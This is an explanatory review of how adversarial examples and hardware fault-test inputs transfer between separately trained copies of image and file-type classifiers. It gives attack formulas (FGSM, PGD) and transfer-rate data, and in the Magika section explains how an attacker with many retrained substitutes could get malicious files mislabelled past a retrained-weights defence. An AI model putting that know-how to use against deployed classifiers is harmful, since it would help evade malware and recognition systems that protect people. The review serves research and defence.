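# Do adversarial inputs and fault tests carry over between models of the same architecture?

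## What it means for an input to carry over

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand possible labels. Its architecture is the number and width of its layers and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers, often many millions, that training sets. The network's answer to an input x, written f(x; θ) when its weights are θ, is the label with the highest score. A second network with the same architecture but other weights θ′ computes a different function and may give the same photograph a different label.

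People in two fields design inputs around one θ and then use them on some θ′. An input carries over if it still works as intended on θ′. Security researchers alter a photograph until a network mislabels it, and want to know whether a network whose weights they have never seen mislabels it too. Hardware engineers look for inputs whose output will change if the chip running the network is defective, and they have to choose those inputs before they know which defect they will face.

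The new weights, θ′, can arise in three ways. First, someone may train the architecture again from scratch. Training starts from random numbers, so it ends at different weights even with the same data and procedure. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that where training examples are sparse, the initial random draw alone determines which label a region of inputs gets. Second, someone may alter a trained copy, for example by training it a little further on new data or by rounding its weights to fewer binary digits. In that case θ′ starts at θ and usually stays near it. Third, a fault may corrupt the copy, in which case θ′ equals θ except where the fault struck. Some faults occur in the arithmetic circuits and change the function the machine computes without changing the stored weights. For those faults, θ′ has to stand for the weights together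 with the state of the hardware.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that lies very close to an ordinary input x but that the network gets wrong. The perturbation budget ε limits how far x′ can be from x. Most often it caps the change to each pixel value, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Digital images usually store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps and a budget of 16/255 by up to sixteen.

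Attackers find x′ with the same machinery that trains networks. Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives for each pixel the direction in which the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

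x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for the step to work. They also explain how invisible changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, the step shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n while the change to each pixel stays at ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard example, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" with high confidence after one FGSM step with ε = 0.007,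 the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

FGSM trusts the gradient at a single point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as one step of a longer search, projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker takes a small step of size α, and the projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests, but cannot prove, that a gradient search seldom fails to find a much more damaging perturbation nearby.

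Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and steps down the gradient of L(θ, x, t) to make t more probable. Neither attack uses θ′, so any success x′ has on other weights is a by-product, but Goodfellow and colleagues already noted that separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered input.

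### Faults and the tests that look for them

A chip can fail in too many ways to list, so test engineers work from a fault model, which specifies the faults they will consider. Under a stuck-at model, a line or memory cell holds 0 or 1 permanently. If the line that carries a number's sign is stuck at "minus", every number sent through it comes out negative. A bit-flip changes one stored binary digit. For example, flipping the leading digit of an 8-bit signed weight of 3 (00000011) changes it to −125. Weight drift changes many weights slightly. It matters most for hardware that stores each weight as the electrical resistance of a cell, because that resistance can stick or drift, as *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* describes. Researchers commonly imitate drift by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, according to *AI Eye Charts*,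 a survey by Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024).

A test pattern is an input whose output the engineer compares with the fault-free output. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook condition for digital circuits, which is that a pattern detects a fault if at least one output bit differs between the fault-free circuit and the faulty one. Its method replaces each binary input with a probability and uses gradients to search for patterns that detect the fault. This is fairly similar to how PGD alters a photograph.

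Fault coverage is the share of a given list of faults that a set of test patterns detects. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) measures it for stuck-at faults in a grid of arithmetic units that runs the image classifier ResNet50. Coverage is 88.7% after the first layer and rises quickly over the first three layers. It cannot reach 100% because the test uses only four input vectors and the network's own weights, which do not exercise every fault.

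### One measure for attacks and tests

A single number can describe how well either kind of input carries over. Let D be a stated distribution of θ′, and let S(x′, θ′) equal 1 if the input does its job on θ′ and 0 if it does not. The input's success probability is

p(x′) = Pr[ S(x′, θ′) = 1 ], with θ′ drawn from D.

D might be "train again from a fresh random start" or "flip each stored bit with probability one in a thousand". To estimate p, one draws many θ′ and counts. Katzir and Elovici did this for attacks. They built adversarial examples on one network, trained 100 more networks that differed only in their initial random weights, and recorded the share of the 100 that each example fooled. For fault tests, Porsia and colleagues describe a method by Meng and colleagues that generates random sets of faults, runs an image on each faulty copy of the network, and records the share of copies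 on which the image's label changes. Both shares estimate p, but with different D and S.

Published figures usually combine results from many inputs. A transfer rate averages over inputs for one source model, on which the attacker optimised them, and one target model. Fault coverage counts a fault as found if any pattern in a set reveals it. Ten patterns that each detect 30% of the faults may therefore together cover from 30% of the faults, if they all detect the same ones, to 100%.

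### What a transfer rate counts

Transfer rates also differ in their denominators. The most careful definition is the conditional one in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025):

transfer rate = Pr[ f(x′; θ′) ≠ y | f(x; θ) = f(x; θ′) = y and f(x′; θ) ≠ y ]

The transfer rate is the share of altered inputs that fool the target, among those that fool the source and that both networks labelled correctly before the alteration. This restriction removes the effects of the two networks' ordinary error rates and of the attack's strength on the source. Other works leave some of these effects in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts inputs that fool both models as a share of all inputs, so an attack that is weak on the source lowers the rate. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) counts every test input that the target gets wrong, whether or not it fooled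 the source, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also keeps failed attacks in the denominator. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses only images that the target classified correctly beforehand.

The choice of which images to count can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of the image classifier Inception v3 from different random starts. They used one copy to alter 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale, and counted any wrong label from the other copy as a success. Among images that fooled the first copy, FGSM succeeded 56% of the time, and a many-step attack that aimed at the least likely label succeeded 13% of the time. Over all 1,000 images, the rates were 52% and 32%, which reduces the difference between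 the attacks from about fourfold to less than twofold.

Ordinary mistakes account for most of that. Such a network mislabels about 22% of unaltered images, and 22% plus 13% of the remaining 78% is roughly 32%. The FGSM figure moves the other way because the attack left the source with an error rate of only 65%, so the count over all images includes many that had already failed to fool the source.

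The attacker's goal and the budget matter even more than the denominator. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran an attack called OPS on the image classifier ResNet-50 and tried the results on three classifiers of other architectures. With a budget of 16/255 and any wrong label accepted, the average success rate on those three was 71.9%. It fell to 14.3% when the budget was cut to 4/255, to 11.7% when the attack had to produce one chosen label at the larger budget, and to 0.3% with both changes. On ResNet-50 itself, the rate was at least 95% in every case. Wang and colleagues suspect that at 16/255 part of the apparent transfer is just damage to the picture, which would lower any classifier's accuracy. Since the architectures differed, these percentages don't show how often attacks transfer between copies of one architecture, but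 they do show that a transfer rate is nearly meaningless without a stated goal and budget.

"Targeted" has two meanings. Katzir and Elovici require only that the source and target models give the same wrong label, while Wang and colleagues require the label that the attacker chose. The two definitions are equivalent if the attack has already produced its chosen label on the source.

### A wrong answer and a changed answer

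Attacks and tests differ most in S, the rule for success. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three rules even for a single network: the network's label for x′ must differ from its own label for x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of x′. The three rules agree if the network was right about x and the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows, but otherwise they can disagree. People rarely have true labels for altered inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, so attack experiments commonly compare the network's label for x′ with y, the true label of x.

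A second network adds another possible point of comparison, namely the intact model's answer to the same altered input:

- An attack succeeds on θ′ if f(x′; θ′) ≠ y.
- A label-comparing test succeeds on θ′ if f(x′; θ′) ≠ f(x′; θ).

The tester does not need to know y. If the intact model labels the input correctly, the two conditions are identical. They differ for an adversarial example, because the attacker built it to make the intact model answer wrongly. An example is a photograph of a cat, altered so that the intact model labels it "dog", which is then shown to a faulty copy.

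| Faulty copy's answer | As an attack | As a test |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | Succeeds: the answer is still wrong | Fails: the answer has not changed, and the tester misses the fault |
| "cat" | Fails: the answer is right | Succeeds: the answer has changed, and the tester finds the fault |
| "bird" | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Suppose that, over some distribution of faults, the faulty copies label the picture "dog" with probability a, "cat" with probability c and anything else with probability b. The picture's success probability is a + b as an untargeted attack and b + c as a test, and the two sum to 1 + b. With only two labels, b is zero, so raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount. With more labels, both can be high only if faults often change the answer to a third label. If the attack was targeted at "dog", the success probabilities are a for the attack and 1 − a for the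 test, however many labels there are. For example, if the copies' answers are 90% "dog", 7% "cat" and 3% "bird", the picture works as an untargeted attack on 93% of the copies and detects the fault in 10% of them.

A high transfer rate to faulty copies is therefore a problem for a tester who compares labels. Such a tester needs an input whose label changes again under an unseen fault, meaning one that played no part in making the test. This matters in practice because the earliest test images for hardware faults that Porsia and colleagues found were adversarial examples, which their designers expected to be highly sensitive to changes in the weights.

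The conflict is weaker for tests that use more than the label. Some of the methods that Porsia and colleagues survey compare the network's confidence scores. If the intact model labels an input "dog" with 97% confidence and the faulty copy labels it "dog" with 80%, such a test can detect the fault even though the attack has carried over.

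## How often attacks carry over between separately trained copies

An attacker who knows everything about a network except its weights can train a copy with the same architecture, data and training program from a new random start, then optimise inputs on that copy. The transfer rate from the copy to the original shows how much an attack depends on the randomness of a single training run. Published rates for this situation range from under 2% to 98%, mostly because the attack methods differ.

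Katzir and Elovici credit the discovery of transfer to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that inputs altered to fool one network often fool others, even others trained on separate data. The result for separate data was surprising because, if a network's weak points were accidents of its particular training examples, a network trained on none of those examples should not share them.

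### Two copies of Inception v3

The two copies of Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained in 2016, here A and B, differed in the order of their training images as well as in their random starts. The results at a budget of 16/255 cover three attacks in both directions:

| Attack | Error rate on its own source | Transfer, A to B | Transfer, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one step away from the correct label | 65–66% | 56% | 58% |
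| Basic iterative: 20 small steps away from the correct label | 78–79% | 46% | 41% |
| Iterative least-likely: 20 small steps towards the label the source finds least likely | 99–100% | 13% | 15% |

The error rates include the source model's ordinary mistakes, but the transfer rates cover only images that the source model labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it.

The attack that was strongest on the source transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps overfit to the weights they are optimised on, but they did not investigate this. Part of the pattern arises because the transfer rates count only images that fooled the source, as the earlier comparison of FGSM with the least-likely attack showed. FGSM fools the source only on the easier images, which are probably easier to fool the copy with too. Over all 1,000 altered images, the basic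 iterative attack nearly ties with FGSM, at 51% to 52%. The least-likely attack still does worse, but it differs from the other two in its aim as well as its strength.

Larger budgets raised the transfer rate of every attack. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the copy by more than 20%. The smaller budget was already enough to fool the source, and the extra change often pushed the image far enough to fool the copy too.

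Attacks carried over only slightly more often when the architecture was exactly the same. Kurakin and colleagues also tried A's images on a version of Inception v3 with a different activation function, the function each unit applies to its total input. The three rates were 58%, 45% and 13%, about the same as for copy B. On Inception v4, a larger redesign, they were 47%, 33% and 9%.

### One source and a hundred targets

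Katzir and Elovici measured what share of 100 retrained target models each adversarial image fooled. This let them distinguish images that fool most copies from images that happen to fool one, which is impossible with a single pair of copies. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the larger network VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They made 100 different adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digits and 100 photographs.

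On average, an adversarial version of an image fooled 8% of the target models on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. When the target also had to give the same wrong label as the source model, the averages fell to 2% and 23%. Success varied widely between images. Most MNIST digits transferred rarely or almost never, and a very few fooled 80% of the targets or more. The choice of digit mattered far more than the choice of version. The standard deviation of the share of targets fooled was 0.02 among versions of one digit and 0.18 across all versions of all digits. On CIFAR-10 these figures were 0.19 and 0.45, so the version mattered there too.

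Katzir and Elovici then tested how much transfer depends on the source model. They trained a second VGG-19 source, attacked the same photographs with identical settings, and checked whether the two versions of each example had the same result on each target. The results matched in 80% of cases, or 82% when the wrong labels had to match. However, in most of these matches both versions had failed. When the researchers removed the examples that had fooled no target from either source, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% for matching labels, so the removed examples must have made up nearly three quarters of the total. Among the rest, whether an attack worked on a given target usually depended on which of two equally good sources the attacker had happened to train.

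The last experiment replaced the 100 MNIST targets with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and work very differently from neural networks. The same altered digits fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the networks that shared the source's architecture. This is probably because forests mislabel many digits after a change of that size in any direction. Testing the forests on random changes of equal size would check this explanation. The result shows that a target with the source's architecture is not always easier to fool than an unrelated one.

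### Stopping at the boundary

The low rates for networks are largely due to the attack that Katzir and Elovici chose, a variant of HopSkipJump. It starts from the original image and a second input that the source assigns to another class, and finds the point on the line between them where the source's label changes. This point lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. The attack then estimates the local slope of the boundary, takes a small step, and repeats the search to get closer to the original image. The final input is only just on the wrong side of the source's boundary.

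An input that only just crosses the source model's boundary fools a copy only if the copy's boundary is at least as close to the original image in that direction. This is unlikely because the search looks for places where the source's boundary is unusually close, and a copy's boundary will tend to be further away there.

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, provide a direct comparison of attacks that stop at the boundary with attacks that go past it. They trained ten copies of each of several architectures from different random starts and tried every copy as source against the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. Their transfer rate is the conditional one defined earlier. PGD, the iterative attack described earlier, uses its whole budget. DeepFool stops soon after crossing the boundary. The attack by Carlini and Wagner looks for a small change too, but has a setting for how far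 the wrong label's score must exceed the others. These are the rates on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner, no margin | Carlini–Wagner, margin of 30 | PGD, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| VGG11 | 15.8% | 6.3% | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 5.3% | 3.4% | 86.8% | 83.0% |

(Batch normalisation rescales the numbers passing between layers.) With the same networks and attack, the larger margin raised the rate on ResNet18 from about 4% to 83%. It also made the alteration more visible. The average length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, on a 0–1 scale) grew from 0.18 to 0.99, and the largest change to any one value from about 5/255 to 22/255. PGD reached a slightly higher rate within its limit of 8/255 by changing many pixels moderately.

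These results also revise the pattern that Kurakin and colleagues noticed, since taking many steps does not in itself prevent transfer. PGD took 40 steps here and is a strong attack on its source model, yet it transferred far better than the attacks designed to make the smallest change.

The number of adversarial examples that transferred barely depended on which of the ten copies served as source or target. PGD examples from one ResNet18 fooled another on 8,166 images on average, with a standard deviation of only 104 across the pairs. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation plays no significant role in transfer. Katzir and Elovici's apparently opposite finding is compatible with this result, because a total over thousands of images can be stable even if different copies resist different images. A second VGG11 still resisted about 41% of the PGD examples that fooled the first,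 so the copies are not interchangeable.

### Is transfer a real threat?

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is "not much of a threat to real-world systems". They have in mind attackers for whom failure has serious consequences. They argue that a spy trying to get past an airport's face recognition would not accept even an 80% chance of success, and that nobody can predict whether a particular altered input will fool a particular unseen network.

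Predicting whether an attack will carry over is less difficult than this suggests, at least in the setting of Katzir and Elovici's experiments. An attacker who knows the architecture, data and training method can do what they did, which was to train 100 private copies and try each altered input on all of them. The target is then one more network from the same process, so an input that fools 90 of the 100 copies should fool the target with a probability of roughly 0.9, or a little less if the attacker picked it as the best of many. The low agreement between two sources doesn't undermine this method, because that experiment compared two different altered inputs, whereas here the attacker tests the same input that will be used on the target.

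Such reliable inputs may even have been common on CIFAR-10. The share of targets that each input fooled had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. With that mean, the standard deviation can be at most 0.48, and it reaches that only if every input fools either all of the targets or none. Taken at face value, the reported spread therefore means that most inputs fooled nearly all the copies or nearly none. Katzir and Elovici say that perfect transfer was extremely rare, but an attacker who needs only 95% success might still find suitable inputs.

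This method fails if the attacker guesses the target's model type wrong. For the altered digits, the correlation between the share of networks fooled and the share of random forests fooled was only 0.24.

Many attackers can also tolerate failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. At 8% per attempt, it takes 26 attempts to reach that chance. The attempts have to be reasonably independent, though, and on MNIST the versions of a single digit tended to succeed or fail together, so the attacker would have to vary the starting image rather than just the perturbation. But someone who sends malicious files to thousands of people needs only a good average success rate.

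*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that faces attackers of this kind. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mislabels a malicious file, the wrong scanner examines it and may miss the malware. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same weights. An obvious remedy was to leave the published version unchanged and use a retrained one with secret weights in Gmail.

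To test this remedy, Nasr and colleagues trained substitutes for the target on data from a similar distribution, with new random starts and a new data order. They attacked 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types. The attack caused a wrong label 90% of the time when it had access to the target's own weights, and 35% of the time when it used a single retrained substitute and changed ten bytes per file. Retraining blocked more than half of the attacks, but 35% is a high success rate for an attacker who can keep sending files.

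The advantage shrank as the attacker trained more substitutes. Nasr and colleagues optimised each file against several retrained networks at once, so the changes had to work on all of them. Adding even one network raised the transfer rate significantly, and with many networks it approached the rate of an attack on the target itself. The substitutes differ only in chance details, so a change that fools all of them probably relies on something that the training process produces every time, and the target is likely to share it. A new random seed therefore forces the attacker to train more copies, but someone with enough computing power can do that.

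Google later deployed a different defence, which scrambles the input with a secret key. These percentages count only wrong labels from the file-type classifier. Gmail has further checks, including rules based on file extensions, and Nasr and colleagues had to get around those too in the one complete demonstration, which they carried out with Google's permission. As evidence about transfer, though, the experiment is close to the situation Katzir and Elovici describe, with an unknown random seed as the main obstacle. It doesn't support their view that the threat is negligible.

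### Training settings and the first steps of training

If copies that start from different random weights share so many weaknesses, something in training must outweigh those differences. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, is one candidate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, another common optimiser, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients.

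Ravikumar and colleagues found that the choice between Adam and SGD strongly affects how often attacks transfer, but which optimiser gives the higher rate depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples transferred between ResNet18 copies 98% of the time when both were trained with Adam and 90% when both were trained with SGD. For VGG11 with batch normalisation, the rates were 49% with Adam and 83% with SGD.

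They also report that attacks made on SGD-trained networks work well on Adam-trained ones but not the other way round. The gap was large for the Carlini–Wagner attack with a margin of 30, which transferred between ResNet18 copies 88% of the time from SGD to Adam and 15% from Adam to SGD. However, the attack changed images much less on Adam-trained ResNet18 networks, where it reached the required margin with an average perturbation length of 0.27, compared with 0.99 on SGD-trained ones. Under PGD, which has a fixed perturbation budget, the ResNet18 transfer rates were 92% from SGD to Adam and 95% from Adam to SGD. Most of the asymmetry on ResNet18 therefore looks like an effect of perturbation size, although on VGG11, PGD still transferred more often from SGD to Adam (78%) than from Adam to SGD (64%).

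Copies can start to resemble each other early in training. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks from independent random starts on differently shuffled data. After every training step, BenShmuel measured the angle between the perturbations an attacker would choose for each network. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Among 100,000 random pairs in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest angle BenShmuel found was 85°.

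Untrained networks behaved like random pairs, with angles near 90°. In a pair of fully connected networks learning to tell cats from dogs, the average angle dropped below 40° after one training step on 128 images. Both networks were still guessing at that point, with 50% accuracy, and began to improve only at the third and tenth steps. BenShmuel saw similar early alignment in convolutional networks, including VGG11 trained on two classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

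BenShmuel's explanation, worked out for fully connected networks, concerns the first layer, where each unit has a list of weights, one for every input value. The first update pushes these lists in related directions, both within a network and between the two networks, even though the networks saw different images. In one test, the updates of different networks were about 74° apart on average, which is only a little below 90° but far outside what chance would produce. If the updates are large compared with the random starting weights, the lists themselves become related, and so do the adversarial directions. Adam strengthens the effect because its first step changes nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient.

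The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, also seems to affect how similar the copies' adversarial directions are. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks to distinguish aeroplanes from cars at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. All of them reached about the same accuracy, but the adversarial directions were much closer together at the higher rate. Two training recipes that give similar accuracy on ordinary images may therefore differ in how easily attacks carry over between their copies.

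These experiments show that separately trained networks become related almost immediately, but they measured angles rather than the share of attacks that would transfer at that stage. BenShmuel also recorded any angle above 90° as its difference from 180°, so an angle of 140° appears as 40°. When the true angle is above 90°, the perturbation that raises one network's loss would tend to lower the other's, and the attack would not carry over.

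### More recent image models

Most of the seed-to-seed measurements come from convolutional networks designed before 2017. Recent work on image models has tended to test transfer between different architectures instead, because an attacker usually doesn't know the target's architecture. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, includes a test in which the attacker optimises images on four convolutional networks together. The baseline attack fools those four networks at least 99% of the time. It fools four transformer-based classifiers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, between 32% and 68% of the time. A retrained copy of one of the convolutional networks would presumably be fooled at a rate somewhere in between, but a benchmark of this design doesn't measure that rate.

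Transfer between different modern architectures can still be high when the budget is large. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used each of four small networks, three convolutional and one a transformer, to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. Eight larger networks of various designs then classified an average of 33% of the altered photographs correctly. This figure reflects the larger networks' ordinary mistakes as well as the successful attacks, so it is not directly comparable with the conditional rates above.

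*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examines models that label what has changed between two aerial or satellite images. Two of the models have the same type of encoder, the part that turns an image into features, but differ elsewhere. Transfer was 26.6% from one to the other, the highest figure for any pair of different models, but only 12.8% in the reverse direction. Even 26.6% is far below the rates that Ravikumar and colleagues measured with PGD between full copies, although the task and the attack settings differ too much to attribute the gap to architecture.

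Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the seed and trained five models for each setting. Their clearest transfer result comes from very small artificial networks in which many classes have to share a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Different training runs can arrange the classes differently in that layer. Attacks transferred between models 5% of the time when the arrangements differed and up to 98% of the time as they converged. Correlations in the training data influence which arrangement a network learns, so the data can determine whether separately trained copies have the same weaknesses.

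## Why attacks carry over: aligned gradients and shared features

An attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation using only the source model. The perturbation also fools the target model if the target's loss rises steeply enough in that direction. Comparing the two models' gradients shows when this happens. The training data help explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients.

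### The first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from a linear approximation. Let gₛ and gₜ be the loss gradients of the source and the target at the input x. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ · gₜ, which is each pixel's change times the matching entry of the gradient, summed over all pixels. If the budget ε limits the length of δ, the best step against the source points along the source's gradient:

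δ = ε · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

Applied to the target, this step gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖gₜ‖ · R, with R = (gₛ · gₜ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gₜ‖)

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target's weights could raise its loss by ε · ‖gₜ‖, and a transferred attack changes the loss by R times that amount. If R is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

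We can calculate this effect exactly for linear models. Suppose a model gives an input x the score w · x and answers correctly if the score is positive. The source model has weights (3, 4), and both the source and the target give x a score of 2. The attacker moves x in the direction −(0.6, 0.8), directly opposite the source's weights.

| Target's weights | Alignment | Fall in target's score per unit of distance | Distance at which the target's answer flips |
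|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), identical to the source | 1 | 5 | 0.400 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 0.417 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | never |

The model with weights (4, −3) is as easy to attack directly as the others, but a step designed for the source doesn't change its score. The model with weights (4, 3) needs a step only 4% longer than the source does. The source's answer flips at a distance of 0.400, where this model's score is still 0.08, so an attack that stops there fails on it. In general, if both models' boundaries are equally far away along their own gradients, the attack has to go 1/R times as far to fool the target as to fool the source.

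This explains why attacks that stop at the source model's boundary rarely transfer between copies, while attacks that go well past it often do. In an extreme case from the supplement to the published version of *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), attacks designed to find the smallest sufficient change to CIFAR-10 images hardly ever worked on a checkpoint of the source model from 20 epochs before the end of training.

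High alignment would almost never arise by chance, so it needs an explanation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) states that the cosine between random directions in H dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/H. For CIFAR-10 images, H is 3,072 and the standard deviation is about 0.018. With an alignment of 0.018, an attack would have to go about 55 times as far as a direct one, and half of all random pairs have a negative alignment. The probability of a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than one in two million. The 40° angles that BenShmuel measured early in training correspond to a cosine of about 0.77.

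The cosine is the right measure only when the budget limits the length of the perturbation. FGSM and PGD usually limit the change to each pixel instead. In the example, the best step against the source under this limit subtracts ε from both values. This lowers the source's score by 7ε and the (4, −3) model's score by ε, so a large enough step fools the target even though the two gradients are perpendicular.

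### Vulnerable targets and unstable sources

Alignment is one of three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify:

- **The target's own vulnerability**, measured by the size of its gradient, ‖gₜ‖. A target with a steep loss is easier to fool from any source.
- **Gradient alignment**, R.
- **The variability of the source's loss surface**, measured by how much the loss at the attacked input varies between source models trained on different samples of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a peak in the loss that exists only in one particular source.

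They tested these factors on handwritten 8s and 9s, using several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of digits, and trained each kind of classifier with both strong and weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function simple. The strongly regularised models were harder to fool and also made better sources, even with only a fifth of the training data. Gradient alignment at the unaltered images predicted how much of a direct attack's effect a transferred attack would achieve. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

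Gradient size and loss-surface variability are comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm. In the digit experiment, one logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model. Two copies of one architecture can be compared, and if their training recipe is the same, their gradients should have similar sizes on average and their loss surfaces similar variability. Alignment is then the main thing that varies between pairs and between images. For such copies, the relevant variability is between random starts rather than between samples of data. Averaging the loss over several copies reduces this variability, which may be why Nasr and colleagues did so much better with many substitutes.

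### Why transfer can be asymmetric

An attack can transfer from one model to another but not back, even though R is the same in both directions. Suppose model A has weights (3, 4) and gives an input a score of 2, while model B has weights (4, 3) and gives it a score of 3. A step of length 0.61 designed for either model fools that model. The step designed for B lowers A's score by 2.93 and fools A too. The step designed for A also lowers B's score by 2.93, but this isn't quite enough to fool B because the input is further from B's boundary.

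A difference in smoothness between two models' loss surfaces can have a similar effect, because the attacker follows only the source's surface. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that attacks transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but poorly from Inception-v2 to VGG. Two models trained with the same recipe don't differ systematically in smoothness, so attacks should transfer between them at roughly equal rates in both directions, as Kurakin and colleagues found for Inception v3. Individual images may still transfer only one way.

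### Shared adversarial directions

The gradient is only the steepest of many directions that can fool a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many of these directions can be mutually perpendicular. In a linear approximation, the squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if a direction must have a cosine of at least α to fool the model, at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can do so. An attacker who can move an input five times the distance to the decision boundary needs only α = 0.2, which allows up to 25 such directions.

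"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports how many orthogonal directions of perturbation fool a source model, and how many of those also fool a target model. On MNIST digits, with perturbations of length up to 5, an average of 44 directions fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of these directions, with length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of only 15 directions fooled the source and 2 transferred, but random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time. Attacks can therefore transfer between models with different gradients, as long as the two sets of directions overlap. Both pairs differed in architecture. Two models with the same architecture would presumably share at least as many directions, but this experiment did not count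 them.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, apply this idea to security testing. They consider it infeasible to map where two models' adversarial directions overlap, so they propose testing a model with attacks built on other models, some with internal activations similar to its own and some with different ones. They cite the figure of about 25 shared dimensions, but it comes from one pair of small networks, and the other pair shared only about two.

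Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. For one pair of neural networks, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart, so a step of about 2 would typically cross both. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit of another class.

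Some of this similarity comes directly from the data, which largely determine the gradient of a simple model. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s without using any model, by shifting each image a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This reduced accuracy from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two linear classifiers that learned nearly the same weights from different subsets of 3s and 7s.

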